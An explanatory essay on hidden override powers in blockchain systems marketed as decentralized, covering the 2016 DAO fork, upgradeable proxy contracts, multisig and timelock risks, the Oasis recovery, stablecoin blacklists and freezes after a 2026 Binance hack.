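# Hidden override powers in systems presented as decentralized or autonomous

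## What "decentralized" and "autonomous" promise, and what an override is

An override is a power to stop, change or reverse what a system does by going outside its ordinary rules. Every bank has several, and few customers object. Overrides are more awkward in systems described by their makers as decentralized (no single party runs them) or autonomous (they run by themselves), because users believe the lack of overrides is much of what they are getting. In the best-known case, in June 2016, someone took about 3.6 million ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, from an investment fund named The DAO. In July most of the network's operators installed software that moved the money out of the taker's reach and made it available to the fund's investors.

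### Trusting the code

A blockchain is a ledger shared by thousands of computers. Each keeps a copy of the same list of transactions, grouped into blocks, and extends it by common rules. In 2016, Ethereum relied on miners, who used computing power to compete for the right to add the next block and earned new coins when they succeeded. To spend from an account, its owner signs a transaction with a private key, a long secret number, and the network recognizes owners only by these signatures. This is the reason for the slogan "not your keys, not your coins". *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, an April 2026 briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, discusses the slogan's limits.

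A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs as written when someone calls it. It can hold money and pay it out when certain conditions are met. Decentralized finance (DeFi) is lending, trading and other financial business that people conduct through smart contracts instead of banks and brokers. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a body whose members vote with tokens, and smart contracts carry out at least part of the result. Members with more tokens usually get more votes.

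The selling point common to all of these is "trustlessness". Molly White explains in *The Oasis "counter-hack" and the centralization of defi* that users don't need to trust the people who wrote the code, provided that anyone can audit it and nobody can ever change it. She adds that blockchains are slow and expensive and have no undo button, so a project that quietly keeps the power to change its code accepts those drawbacks for little benefit. Ethereum's website, as Ethereum Classic (2016) later quoted it back to the founders, promised that software on the network would run "exactly as programmed", with no room for fraud, censorship or meddling by outsiders.

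### The DAO theft and the fork

The company Slock.it designed The DAO as a venture fund without managers. Investors sent in ether, received tokens, and were to vote on which projects to finance. *Now the Code Runs Itself* (Reijers, Wuisman and colleagues, 2018) reports that The DAO raised the equivalent of US$150 million in 28 days. Under its terms, the code was final, and no explanation or other document could add to what it provided.

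DuPont (2017), in *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance*, describes how an investor who wanted to leave could "split" from the fund into a child DAO and take a share of the ether. Because of a flaw in the code, the contract paid out that share before it updated the investor's balance, so a program could request the payment repeatedly against the same old balance. On June 17 an unknown person did this until about 30% of the fund, worth some US$55 million, was in a child DAO. The fund's rules delayed withdrawals from child DAOs, which left time to debate what to do about the money.

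The contract had no means of retrieving stolen funds, and Reijers and colleagues point out that Ethereum had no procedure for declaring an emergency or choosing who would act in one. Within hours, by DuPont's account, a member of the Ethereum Foundation (the non-profit body behind the network) had gathered leading developers in a closed chat channel, and the group pressed the big exchanges to halt trading in ether. Some resisted before agreeing. A week later, Szilágyi (2016), in *DAO Wars*, presented a milder plan, a "soft fork" in which miners could choose to freeze the fund's money by refusing its transactions. The developers abandoned it after learning that it would open the network to denial-of-service attacks.

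That left a hard fork, a change that the existing software rejects, so every operator must either install the new version or stay on the old ledger. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote for the Foundation on July 15 that neither it nor any other single entity could make the decision. Wilcke also announced that the Foundation's developers would use an online poll, the "carbonvote", to set the default in Geth, their version of the Ethereum software. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) describes the poll's method, which weights each vote by the number of coins the voter holds.

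*Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019) reports that 87.28% of the vote in the poll favored the fork. But turnout was 4.5%, according to Finance Magnates, citing Ethereum's founder, Vitalik Buterin. If that is a share of all ether, as the coin-weighted method suggests, holders of just under 4% of the currency voted yes. Opponents also complained that the organizers had called the poll unofficial until the day before they relied on it.

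The fork then made a narrow change, which Detrio (2017), in *EIP-779*, the technical record of the change, calls an "irregular state change". The general rules of the network stayed as they were, but at block 1,920,000, on July 20, the new software moved all the ether in a fixed list of accounts into one recovery contract, without any of the account holders signing anything. Investors could then hand in 100 DAO tokens for each ether. The theft is still recorded in the earlier blocks, and unrelated payments stood, so it is not quite right to describe the fork as rolling back the ledger, as DuPont and others do. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, put the sum moved at about 12 million ether, far more than the thief had taken, because the fork also moved ether that friendly hackers had pulled into a "Whitehat DAO". About 85% of miners were on the new chain when Buterin wrote; Reijers and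 colleagues give 89%.

*The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025) describes the DAO fork as a fast intervention by a fairly small, influential group, which miners, exchanges and users then ratified by adopting it. That seems about right, and the ratification mattered because miners could have refused. Still, the people who wrote the software also chose its default setting and organized the timetable, and some had money at stake. Buterin was one of The DAO's twelve "curators". Fortune (2016) reported the charge of conflicts of interest at the time, along with the objection that "code is law" and that even reversing a crime would break that principle. Supporters of the fork answered that humans should keep the final say, that the sum was large enough to justify intervening, and that acting would keep regulators away.

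### Why the old chain survived

The new software included a setting for users who opposed the fork, and a minority of miners kept extending the unaltered ledger under the name Ethereum Classic. The chain nearly died while it had only their conviction to sustain it. CoinJournal's *The Night Poloniex Listed Ethereum Classic* describes a miner who solved some 31 blocks in a row because hardly anyone else was left, and who was thinking of giving up. Less than two hours later, the exchange Poloniex began trading the old chain's coin. *Onward from the Hard Fork* (Buterin, 2016) explained that everyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned the same amount on both chains. There were therefore plenty of potential sellers, and the coin soon had a price high enough to make mining worthwhile. *ETC exchange trading and other news* (Arvicco, 2016) reported that by July 24 it was the most active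 market against bitcoin on Poloniex.

The founders of Ethereum Classic wrote principles under which nobody may reverse or modify ledger history for any reason. Even these purists kept the right to fork the code for upgrades and repairs, but they gave up using forks to favor some account holders over others.

A hard fork is a mild override in one respect, because people who dislike it can stay on the old chain. White doubts that this protects users much. When Ethereum replaced mining with another system in September 2022, the large issuers of stablecoins (tokens meant to hold the value of a dollar) supported only the new version, and the rival chain that kept mining became "a ghost town". In 2016, by contrast, an exchange supported the old chain.

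### What can be done, by whom, and who knows

An override can be described by what its holder can do, who that holder is, and who knows about it. The 2016 fork was unusual in all three respects. The power extended to any balance on the network, its holders emerged only as they used it, and no investor in The DAO could have looked it up beforehand. Most overrides in DeFi are more definite, with a particular key or committee able to call a particular function. The power is a backstop, meaning that someone keeps it ready whether or not anyone ever uses it. These overrides differ most in how much users can find out about them.

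Some interventions are kept secret. In May 2021 the Terra network's stablecoin lost its dollar peg and then regained it after a trading firm stepped in to rescue it, as White recounts from a later complaint by the US securities regulator. Terra's founder, Do Kwon, credited a "self-healing" mechanism. The coin collapsed for good a year later. This is a borderline case of an override, because propping up a price takes a lot of money but no special key, but users who believed the algorithm had restored the price were still misled.

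Other powers are disclosed in the documentation, but the marketing suggests they don't exist. In early 2023 the developers of Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, wrote plainly in their documents that its security depended on several anonymous individuals. These people controlled a multisig, an account that acts only when enough of its key holders sign, and could use it to replace the core contracts without any delay. Users had about US$913 million on the network at the time. A user who hadn't read the documents and knew only the general pitch of DeFi, that there is nobody users need to trust, would have believed the opposite. Travers Smith suspects a similar gap at Arbitrum, another such network, whose security council moved stolen ether without the owner's key in April 2026. The power was apparently part of the design, but users may not have known about it.

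An override power can also be visible on the blockchain but unreadable to nearly everyone. In February 2023 the company behind Oasis, a DeFi application, acted on an English court order and used its multisig to take stolen funds out of a hacker's account. The program delayed changes by 30 minutes so that observers could react, but the signers first set the delay to zero. All of this was on the public ledger as it happened, yet Blockworks Research, a specialist outlet, took three days to notice and report it. Ordinary users benefit from such openness only if an expert is likely to be looking.

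### A grid of scope and authority

Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, sort overrides by the first two of those questions. Scope is how much the action affects, in five steps from a whole network down to single accounts. Authority is who can trigger it, whether a signer set (a fixed group of key holders), a delegated body (a council or committee with a limited mandate), or a governance process (a formal vote or a broad, coordinated effort like the 2016 fork). There are fifteen combinations of scope and authority, and Elem and Talmon find at least one real example of each. The table shows one example for each scope.

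| Scope | What the override touches | Example from Elem and Talmon | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Every application on a chain | Halt of BNB Chain during a US$570 million exploit, October 2022 | Signer set |
| Asset | One token, whoever holds it | Tether's freeze of US$182 million of its own dollar token | Signer set |
| Protocol | One whole application | Emergency pause by a committee of Balancer, a token exchange | Delegated body |
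| Module | One feature of an application | MakerDAO's pause of its swap facility for the stablecoin USDC, March 2023 | Governance process |
| Account | Chosen addresses only | StakeWise's destruction and reissue of US$20.7 million in tokens | Delegated body |

The grid reflects two trade-offs. A narrow override spares bystanders but requires better tools and firmer evidence about whom to target. A small group of signers can act within minutes but relies more on personal discretion, while a vote has more legitimacy but may finish after the money is gone. Real cases can span more than one category. After a theft from the exchange Cetus in May 2025, a delegated body on the Sui network froze US$162 million of the stolen assets, and a later vote backed by 90.9% of the stake authorized their recovery.

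Elem and Talmon compare the three authorities to oligarchy, representative democracy and direct democracy, and they place the DAO fork in the last group. That makes the fork look closer to direct democracy than it was, because the poll was weighted by coins, had 4.5% turnout, and concerned a proposal that a few developers had drafted. The grid shows none of this. It also leaves out the third question, who knows about the override, so two networks can occupy the same cell even if one publicizes its freeze function and the other leaves it in the code. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchain networks that found working functions for freezing funds in 16, and another 19 that could add them with minor changes.

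### Wanted in a crisis, resented otherwise

Elem and Talmon call the underlying conflict the "immutability–intervention paradox". Users demand that somebody step in during a theft, but at all other times the power to do so looks like a back door. That power may lower confidence in a system, and therefore the system's value, even if nobody ever uses it.

Opinion on Ethereum seems to have followed that pattern. About three years after the fork, The Defiant reported on a poll asking how much ether would have to be at stake for people to support a similar rescue. Of almost 14,600 respondents, 63% said intervention is never acceptable. The two polls are hard to compare because one weighted votes by coins and the other counted whoever responded. The Defiant suggested that people may have learned from 2016, changed their minds for other reasons, or found it easier to be strict when the money was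 hypothetical.

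## How a few signers can replace a running program's code

Nobody can edit a smart contract's code once it is on Ethereum. Developers who expect to change a program later must make it an upgradeable contract, which lets someone replace the code while the address and funds stay the same. The DAO was not upgradeable, so its rescuers had to change the whole network, and every operator was free to refuse their software. Whoever holds the right keys to an upgradeable contract can replace its code in a transaction or two, and users cannot refuse the change.

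### One address, borrowed logic

The usual design, the proxy pattern, splits a program into two contracts. Users deal with the proxy, which holds their money and the account records. The instructions for handling that money are in a separate logic contract, and the proxy keeps that contract's address among its records. Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *UPC Sentinel*, describe what happens when somebody calls such a program. Take a user who wants to withdraw savings:

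1. The call reaches the proxy, which has no withdrawal function of its own.
2. Ethereum therefore runs the proxy's fallback function, a piece of code for any call the contract doesn't recognize.
3. The fallback function looks up the stored address and runs the code there, using an instruction named `delegatecall`.
4. This instruction treats the borrowed code as part of the proxy, so the code reads and rewrites the proxy's records and pays out the proxy's money.

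To upgrade the program, the developer publishes a new logic contract and then calls a function, the "setter", that overwrites the stored address. Users still send the same withdrawal requests to the proxy, but the new code handles them. That code may only fix a bug, but it has full control of the proxy's money, so it could also send everyone's savings to the developer. Anyone who can change the stored address therefore controls what the program does and where its money goes.

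Normally the program checks that the person calling the setter is an approved administrator. *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found 15 contracts without a proper check, which anyone could potentially take over. Administrators can also control many programs at once. *Proxy Hunting* (Bodell, Meisami and Duan, 2023) identified 11 variants of the proxy design. In one of them, the "beacon", any number of proxies look up their logic address in a single shared contract, so one change there replaces the code of all of them.

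Upgrades are easy to get wrong, partly because the borrowed code finds the proxy's records by position rather than name. Bodell and colleagues describe a program, DexProxy, whose new version listed its variables in a different order. When the owner switched off a sale, the new code wrote that setting over part of the owner's address. The contract stopped recognizing its owner, which made further upgrades effectively impossible.

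Being unable to upgrade a program can be worse. Qasse (2024), in *Immutable Yet Mutable*, recalls a flaw in a wallet contract from the company Parity that permanently locked up more than US$150 million in ether in 2017. But Qasse also compared successive versions of upgraded contracts and found that only 38% of upgrades effectively dealt with vulnerabilities, while the other 62% left old ones in place or introduced new ones. Those figures come from automated scanners, which flag plenty of code that no thief could exploit, so I don't think they show that most upgrades make a program more dangerous. They do suggest that being able to repair a program often doesn't lead to a successful repair. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) reports 31,407 upgrade-related issues and four types of risk that the public overlooks.

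On some networks, programs can be changed by default. White notes that on Solana, the account that publishes a program can keep changing it unless the publisher sets it up differently.

### Powers that need no new code

An admin key is a cryptographic key whose holder can call functions closed to ordinary users. The setter is the broadest of these functions, but narrower ones can do as much damage. *Definition and Detection of Centralization Defects in Smart Contracts* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reviews 139 relevant forum posts and 49 audit reports to identify which functions worry developers and auditors.

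Minting means creating new tokens. Someone who can mint without limit can create and sell so many that the other holders' tokens become nearly worthless. In March 2024 an attacker used the minting function of a small project, MUMI, to take about US$35,000. A token's owner who can set the transfer fee to any level can also set it to 100%, so that a payment between two users goes entirely to the owner.

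Control over price sources is less obvious. A lending program values a borrower's collateral using prices from an outside data feed, or oracle. Anyone who can substitute a different feed can make the program accept worthless tokens as collateral for a real loan. White points out that a compromised supplier could also hurt users of programs that seem well protected themselves. The lending service Aave, for instance, relies on price feeds from Chainlink.

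Bridges, which move tokens from one blockchain to another, often have further override functions. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) lists functions with names like "rescue" and "sweep" that move the money a bridge holds without any user requesting a transfer. Another kind replaces the parties who verify transfers, so whoever can call it can appoint verifiers who will approve anything.

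Developers have reasons to keep many of these functions, and leaving them open to everyone would be worse than restricting them. *Trusting a Smart Contract Means Trusting Its Owners* (Lamby, Zieglmeier and Ziegler, 2023) describes this as a dilemma. Restricting dangerous functions, as security guides recommend, creates a privileged person whose key is worth stealing. The common compromise is to divide the privilege among several people.

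### The arithmetic of a multisig

A multisig acts only when at least m of its n keys sign. Suppose, for illustration, that a thief has a 10% chance of getting each key over some period, independently of the others. For a 2-of-5 multisig, the chance that the thief gets no keys is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and the chance of getting exactly one is 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 33%. In the remaining 8% of cases, the thief has two or more keys and controls the account.

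In general, if p is the chance of losing one key, the chance that a thief gets enough of them is

P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to k = n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k keys out of n. The same formula gives the chance that a multisig gets stuck because its signers have lost too many keys to reach the threshold. That happens when n − m + 1 keys are gone. The table uses 10% for both risks.

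| Multisig | Chance that a thief can act | Chance that the owners can't |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2-of-5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 4-of-12 | 2.6% | 1.7 in ten million |
| 5-of-9 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 9-of-12 | 1.7 in ten million | 2.6% |

A 2-of-5 multisig mostly protects against lost keys and is barely safer against theft than a single key. A 9-of-12 multisig looks almost impossible to steal from, but its signers run a real risk of being unable to act in an emergency.

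### When the keys fail together

All of this assumes that the theft of one key doesn't make the theft of another more likely. That assumption fails if three companies hold four of the twelve keys each and a break-in at a company exposes all four. If each company has a 10% chance of a break-in, each key is as safe as before. But a thief who breaks into all three companies has enough keys, and the chance of that is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, about 6,000 times the figure in the table. If a single company employs all twelve signers, the chance rises to 10%, the same as for one key.

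The same calculation applies when the shared weakness is a device. Twelve signers in twelve countries who keep their keys on the same model of hardware wallet are all exposed if somebody finds a way into that model.

A thief may not need the keys, because honest signers can approve a theft if they all believe the same false information. If there is a 1% chance that someone fools enough of them at once, the risk for the 2-of-5 rises only from 8.1% to 9.1%. The risk for the 9-of-12 rises to just over 1%, about 60,000 times what it was. Adding more signers who rely on the same information would hardly help.

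Bridges provide the best evidence that this matters in practice. Ahmadvand and colleagues collected 72 bridge hacks from June 2021 to July 2026. In 11 of them, the attackers obtained enough signing keys to approve a release of funds. These were the costliest kind, with reported losses of US$1.095 billion. In another seven, with losses of US$318 million, the attackers fed the signers a forged event instead of stealing signing keys. At the Ronin bridge, thieves got five of nine keys. If each key had independently carried a 10% risk of theft, the chance of losing at least five would have been about one in 1,100. These signers were approving ordinary transfers, not overrides, but a multisig that guards a setter can fail in the same ways.

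Outsiders have trouble checking whether signers are independent. The blockchain shows how many addresses must sign, but Ahmadvand and colleagues warn that different addresses don't prove that different people control them. They would want to know whether the signers share an organization, an infrastructure account, an upstream provider or the software that reads the other chain. Outsiders can also underestimate how many people share control. When Ahmadvand and colleagues sent their assessments of 37 tokens to the teams responsible, the most common objection was that an address that looked like a single key was really under joint control through arrangements off the blockchain. That may well be true, but nobody can confirm it from the ledger.

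A multisig with a threshold of one lets any signer act alone, however many signers it lists. Some multisigs also have add-on modules that can act without the owners' signatures, so even the number of required signatures can be misleading.

### Delays and the exit window

A timelock forces a delay between announcing a change and putting it into effect. Bodell and colleagues describe one in EnclavesDEX, a token exchange. To replace the code, an administrator first calls a function that records the address of the proposed code and a date two weeks ahead. A separate upgrade function switches the program to that address, but it fails if anyone calls it before the recorded date.

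The delay gives users an exit window, the time they have to withdraw before the change takes effect. It protects them only if

delay > time to notice + time to withdraw.

A 48-hour timelock protects a user who learns of an upgrade after a day and can withdraw within an hour, but not one who is on holiday or whose money is in a loan that takes three days to unwind. Withdrawals also have to keep working until the window ends, so a timelock on upgrades gives little protection if the same signers can switch off withdrawals immediately.

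The signers must also be unable to shorten the delay. Ahmadvand and colleagues found that some timelocks include a role that can bypass the wait, and they count any such role as a route with no delay. This seems right, since an attacker who has the keys will take the fastest route available. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) similarly recommends asking who can delay, veto, modify or bypass a change after token holders have voted to approve it.

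Attackers tend to move quickly once they have control. Ahmadvand and colleagues have timing data for seven bridge hacks that began with a privileged change, such as a new owner or a new set of signers. In four of them, the money was gone within an hour. At DIMO, the theft came 24 seconds after a malicious upgrade. Seven cases are few, but they show why an alarm is little use without a delay. The highest score in Ahmadvand and colleagues' proposed rating system requires a delay of at least 48 hours with no bypass, a cutoff they describe as a judgment call.

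A bad change still takes effect after a delay unless someone cancels it, and users who haven't left by then are stuck with it. Giving a guardian or committee the power to cancel changes creates another override, which someone then has to supervise.

Timelocks also delay good changes. In September 2021 an upgrade to Compound, a large lending program, introduced a bug that paid out tokens it shouldn't have. Every upgrade had to wait seven days, so the developers could not fix the bug immediately, and Bodell and colleagues put the resulting loss at US$100 million. They recommend that projects with a delay also have an emergency upgrade or a way to pause the program. But an emergency upgrade restores the power to change code instantly, which the timelock was meant to remove. A pause is a smaller exception to the delay, and it can limit the damage until the fix takes effect.

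### Oasis and the Wormhole money

The Oasis case of February 2023 involved a proxy, a multisig and a timelock that did not protect anyone. It began a year earlier, when a hacker took 120,000 wrapped ether (a token that represents ether), then worth about US$320 million, from the Wormhole bridge. Jump Crypto, part of the trading firm that had bought Wormhole's developer, put in US$325 million of its own money to cover the loss. The hacker ignored an offer of US$10 million for returning the funds.

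In January 2023 the hacker began using the stolen money for leveraged bets on ether. Some of these went through Oasis, a service for managing loans on the lending system MakerDAO. The hacker opened two accounts, called vaults, and switched on a feature that would automatically sell if prices fell. The feature needed access to the vaults to do that. It ran on an upgradeable contract whose code could be replaced by four of twelve signers.

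According to Oasis, a group of well-meaning hackers contacted it on the evening of February 16 and showed that the multisig could be used to retrieve the assets. White guesses that the group was Jump itself, which had the most to gain, but that is unproven. Five days later, Jump had an order from the High Court of England and Wales directing Oasis to take all necessary steps to retrieve the assets. White infers from how quickly the order came that Oasis did not contest it.

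The recovery then went as follows:

1. The signers added a new member to the multisig, a wallet that White thinks Jump almost certainly controlled.
2. They set the delay on upgrades, until then 30 minutes, to zero.
3. They replaced the code of the automation contract with a version that let them take control of the hacker's vaults.
4. Jump paid off the US$78 million that the hacker had borrowed and took out the collateral, two kinds of staked-ether tokens worth about US$219.5 million.

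The net recovery was therefore a little over US$140 million. In ether, Jump got back roughly 89,000 of the 120,000 stolen. White writes that the tokens were worth some 137,500 ether, and repaying the loan cost the equivalent of roughly 49,000 at the same prices. Without subtracting the loan, Jump would appear to be about 17,500 ether better off than before the theft.

Neither company said anything in public before Blockworks Research broke the story, and neither answered its request for comment. Oasis published a statement 25 minutes after the story appeared. Oasis may have been planning an announcement anyway, as White acknowledges, but the timing looks bad.

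In the statement, Oasis blamed a "previously unknown vulnerability in the design of the admin multisig access", a claim White treats with sarcasm. The company almost certainly knew that its signers could replace the code, because it had built in a delay for such replacements. It is more believable that nobody had realized new code could be used to seize a customer's vault. Either way, customers had been exposed to that risk all along.

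The delay never gave real protection, because the people it was meant to restrain could remove it. A half-hour delay would probably have been too short in any case, since specialists took three days to notice.

The twelve keys weren't independent either. A company, Oazo, ran Oasis, and White thinks the signers were probably all its employees. If a thief had an independent 10% chance of getting each key, the chance of getting at least four of the twelve would be 2.6%. But a court order to the company would reach all its employees at once, as would a threat from a less scrupulous government. White doubts that many signers would go to prison for a principle.

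Few people will feel sorry for the hacker, and a court approved the recovery. The objection is more that Jump had the money and lawyers to get a court order within days, while most customers who lose their savings to a thief do not.

### How common these powers are

White lists several projects larger than Oasis whose code a multisig could also replace at the time. They included the exchanges PancakeSwap, SushiSwap and Balancer, and the networks Arbitrum, which held US$1.89 billion, and Polygon, which held US$1.14 billion. Polygon promised in its documents to introduce timelocks and eventually remove the multisigs. The exchange Uniswap, by contrast, used contracts that nobody could change.

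Researchers have tried to count such powers across whole blockchains. Besides the studies already mentioned, *An Empirical Study of Proxy Smart Contracts at the Ethereum Ecosystem Scale* covers every contract on Ethereum. The results differ a great deal:

| Study | Contracts examined | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodell and colleagues | 861,657 on eight blockchains, from 2017 to 2022 | Search of source code for a delegating fallback function and a setter | 8,815 upgradeable proxies (1.02%) |
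| Li and colleagues | 60,251,064 on Ethereum, up to June 2023 | Search of compiled code for typical names of upgrade functions, plus transaction records | 1,938,727 upgradeable contracts (3.2%), or 91,959 without factory-made copies |
| Lin and colleagues | 244,424 on Ethereum, downloaded in November 2023 | Analysis of source code for functions that need special permission | 82,446 with at least one of six defects (33.7%) |
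| Qasse | More than 44 million on Ethereum | Tracing of `delegatecall` instructions in compiled code | 3% upgradeable |
| *An Empirical Study of Proxy Smart Contracts* | All contracts on Ethereum | Detection of proxies in compiled code | 2,031,422 proxies |

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Of the 1.9 million upgradeable contracts that Li and colleagues found, about 1.5 million were near-identical proxies that the art marketplace OpenSea had created for its sellers, each of whom owned one. Li and colleagues removed these and other contracts that a "factory" contract had produced, which cut the total by 95%. The count of two million proxies needs the same caution. Some proxies are simply users' wallets, and being able to change the code of your own wallet gives you no power over anyone else. Etherscan, a website for looking up Ethereum transactions, explains that these wallets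 are built as proxies because it costs less than giving each one a full copy of the code.

The percentages are also a poor guide to the money at stake, since a forgotten test contract counts as much as a large bank-like program. The 1% of contracts that Bodell and colleagues identified held over US$3 billion in September 2022, most of it on Ethereum. The 91,959 contracts in Li and colleagues' reduced count held about 1.025 million ether.

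Each method misses some contracts. Most contracts on Ethereum have no public source code, so the methods of Bodell and colleagues and of Lin and colleagues cannot analyze them. Li and colleagues can read the compiled code but may miss an upgrade function with an unusual name. To improve on these methods, Ebrahimi and colleagues combined compiled code with records of actual calls. Their detector found 99.3% of the upgradeable proxies in one test set, with no false alarms, and they corrected labeling errors in the data that Bodell and colleagues had released. However, it recognizes only proxies that someone has used at least once, so it would miss a malicious proxy that no one has used yet.

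Lin and colleagues come closest to measuring who holds the power. They report that 30.3% of contracts let an administrator change important settings without a timelock, and nearly as many let a single key do it. A single key could replace a proxy's code in 1.4% of contracts and mint tokens in 2.4%. When they checked 96 contracts that their tool had passed, 14 had a defect. If that rate holds for the other contracts it passed, the true share with at least one defect is around 40%, rather than the third that the tool found.

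The settings counted as important include many minor ones, so the figure doesn't mean that 40% of contracts can rob their users. Many of the contracts are also small tokens that hardly anyone owns. Some developers may have handed control to a separate multisig or timelock contract, which the source code won't show. Lin and colleagues searched transaction records for such transfers and found them in fewer than 2% of the flagged cases for each defect they checked, so most developers seem not to have added this protection.

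None of these studies can identify the key holders or show how they protect their keys. Lamby and colleagues argue that code analysis will never reveal this, and that auditors should examine the people as well as the program. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) still lists as an open question whether projects with more users put their upgrades under better control. The rating site L2BEAT grades individual networks and bridges by how much trust their design requires, but for the great majority of upgradeable contracts, users have to rely on the project's own assurance that twelve signers are really twelve independent people.

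## Pausing, freezing and moving funds without the owner's signature

Many override functions do one thing, such as blocking an address or stopping withdrawals, and a few people can use them within minutes. Their biggest test came on October 29, 2026, when hackers took more than US$6 billion from the exchange Binance, the largest crypto theft on record. Companies and committees stopped a little under half of it, using powers that ranged from a blacklist for one token to control over a whole network. In early December, it was still undecided who should get the money.

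### Issuers' blacklists

Tether issues USDT and Circle issues USDC, the two biggest stablecoins. Each stablecoin runs on a smart contract that records how many tokens every address holds. The issuer can add an address to a blacklist in that contract, and the contract then rejects any transfer out of the address. The owner still has the private key and can see the balance, but can't spend it. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so nobody keeps such a list for them.

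Tether can also destroy the tokens at a blacklisted address and issue the same number to someone else. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) puts the total Tether has returned at about US$1.2 billion. Circle's contract has no function for reissuing frozen tokens, so victims have to wait for some other arrangement after a freeze.

Issuers also freeze money that wasn't stolen. In January 2026 Tether froze US$182 million in USDT, which Elem and Talmon connect to PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company. They also list Circle's blocking of US$75,000 linked to Tornado Cash, a service that hides where coins came from, and World Liberty Financial's blacklisting of US$107 million of its own token belonging to the investor Justin Sun. The issuers used the same kind of function in all these cases. An issuer decides under its own policies and any laws that bind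 it, and a holder may learn of the decision only when a transfer fails.

The hackers who stole from Binance emptied wallets on ten blockchains, mostly in the 20 minutes or so after 20:05 UTC, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Tether froze 971.1 million USDT 37 minutes after the main sweep, and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later. By November 1, Tether had frozen more than 1.5 billion USDT in total, according to Chowdhary's *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (2026).

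The analytics firm Elliptic put the theft at US$6.43 billion and the frozen assets at US$2.85 billion, or 44%, according to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026). Binance's own count was about US$3 billion frozen out of US$6.3 billion, or about 48%, and EconoTimes' *Binance Says Partners Froze About $3 Billion in Stolen Assets After Hack* (2026) describes the freezing as the combined work of Binance's partners. The small gap between the two counts may only reflect different prices and dates.

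The kind of asset mattered at least as much as the issuers' speed. Novaknown, citing the analytics firm TRM Labs, reports that the hackers still held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about US$2.4 billion, which no issuer could freeze. Basis Desk contrasts the 44% with a recovery of about 3% after a theft from the exchange Bybit in 2025. That comparison overstates the issuers' success, because frozen money has not yet been recovered and the Bybit thieves took mostly ether.

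As of November 22, Binance had not confirmed how much it had received back, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). The firms holding the frozen tokens wanted a formal legal basis before returning anything. Basis Desk's *Binance Wins Abu Dhabi Court Order to Recover Frozen Hack Assets* (2026) reports that a court in Abu Dhabi's financial free zone ordered 18 of these firms, including Circle and World Liberty Financial, to keep the tokens frozen. On December 1 the court approved a six-week deadline for handing over the assets. Binance must keep the assets separate while the parties litigate who owns them, according to Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026).

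Tether and Circle acted within an hour on their own judgment, and a judge considered the matter weeks later. With money moving this fast, it's hard to see how a court could have gone first. But a mistaken freeze harms the owner of the funds. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, notes that the hackers did not own every wallet the issuers targeted, and warns that people who merely receive tainted tokens could lose access to their own funds. Someone in that position would need to persuade the issuer or a court without Binance's legal budget.

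### Balancer's pause windows

Developers can build a pause into an application, which makes the program refuse some or all requests until somebody lifts the pause. A pause can be quick because nobody has to identify the thief first, but it also locks up every honest user's money. Elem and Talmon describe this as a trade-off between safety, meaning that bad transactions don't go through, and liveness, meaning that good ones eventually do. A narrower pause preserves more liveness. For instance, a lending program under attack can stop forced sales of borrowers' collateral while still letting people deposit and repay.

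Users may worry that someone will pause a program for bad reasons, so some developers let the power to pause it expire. Balancer, an exchange where people trade against shared pools of tokens, gave its pools a pause window, and once a pool's window closed, nobody could pause it.

In November 2025 an attacker exploited a flaw shared by several pools and drained those whose pause windows had expired. An automatic pause stopped pools whose windows were still open, including the version called CSPv6.

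An expiry date on the power to pause makes sense if dangerous bugs tend to show up early. This bug didn't, and the pools with the longest clean record had the least protection. One exploit can't settle how long the power should last, but it weakens the idea that a contract stops needing it after running safely for a while. A permanent power to pause is also much easier to defend than a permanent power to replace the code, because a pause key is less attractive to steal than an upgrade key. A thief who gets a pause key can hold up withdrawals, perhaps for ransom, but can't take the money.

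### The same flaw on other networks

Balancer's flawed code ran on several networks, in its own pools and in other developers' copies, and the overrides that followed varied widely in scope. Berachain's operators halted their entire network. On Gnosis Chain, the board that supervises the bridge to Ethereum froze tokens in November, and a hard fork in December recovered US$9.4 million. Sonic used a function named `freezeAccount` against only the attacker's address.

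Sonic's freeze was the narrowest of these and affected no one else, but the attacker got around it. A freeze of this kind stops an account from sending transactions or paying their fees. But many tokens also accept a permission that the owner signs privately and any other account can submit. A thief who still has the private key can sign such a permission and let a second, unfrozen account collect the tokens. An effective freeze has to cover every way to move funds out of an account, including those built into tokens that the network's operators didn't write.

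### Networks that can freeze accounts

Bybit had its own reasons to study network freezes, having lost US$1.46 billion in February 2025, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026). It scanned 166 networks and found working freeze functions in 16. Some networks write the blocked addresses into their software, as BNB Chain did after its 2022 exploit, so operators have to install a new version before a new address is blocked. Others read the addresses from a list that operators can change while the network runs.

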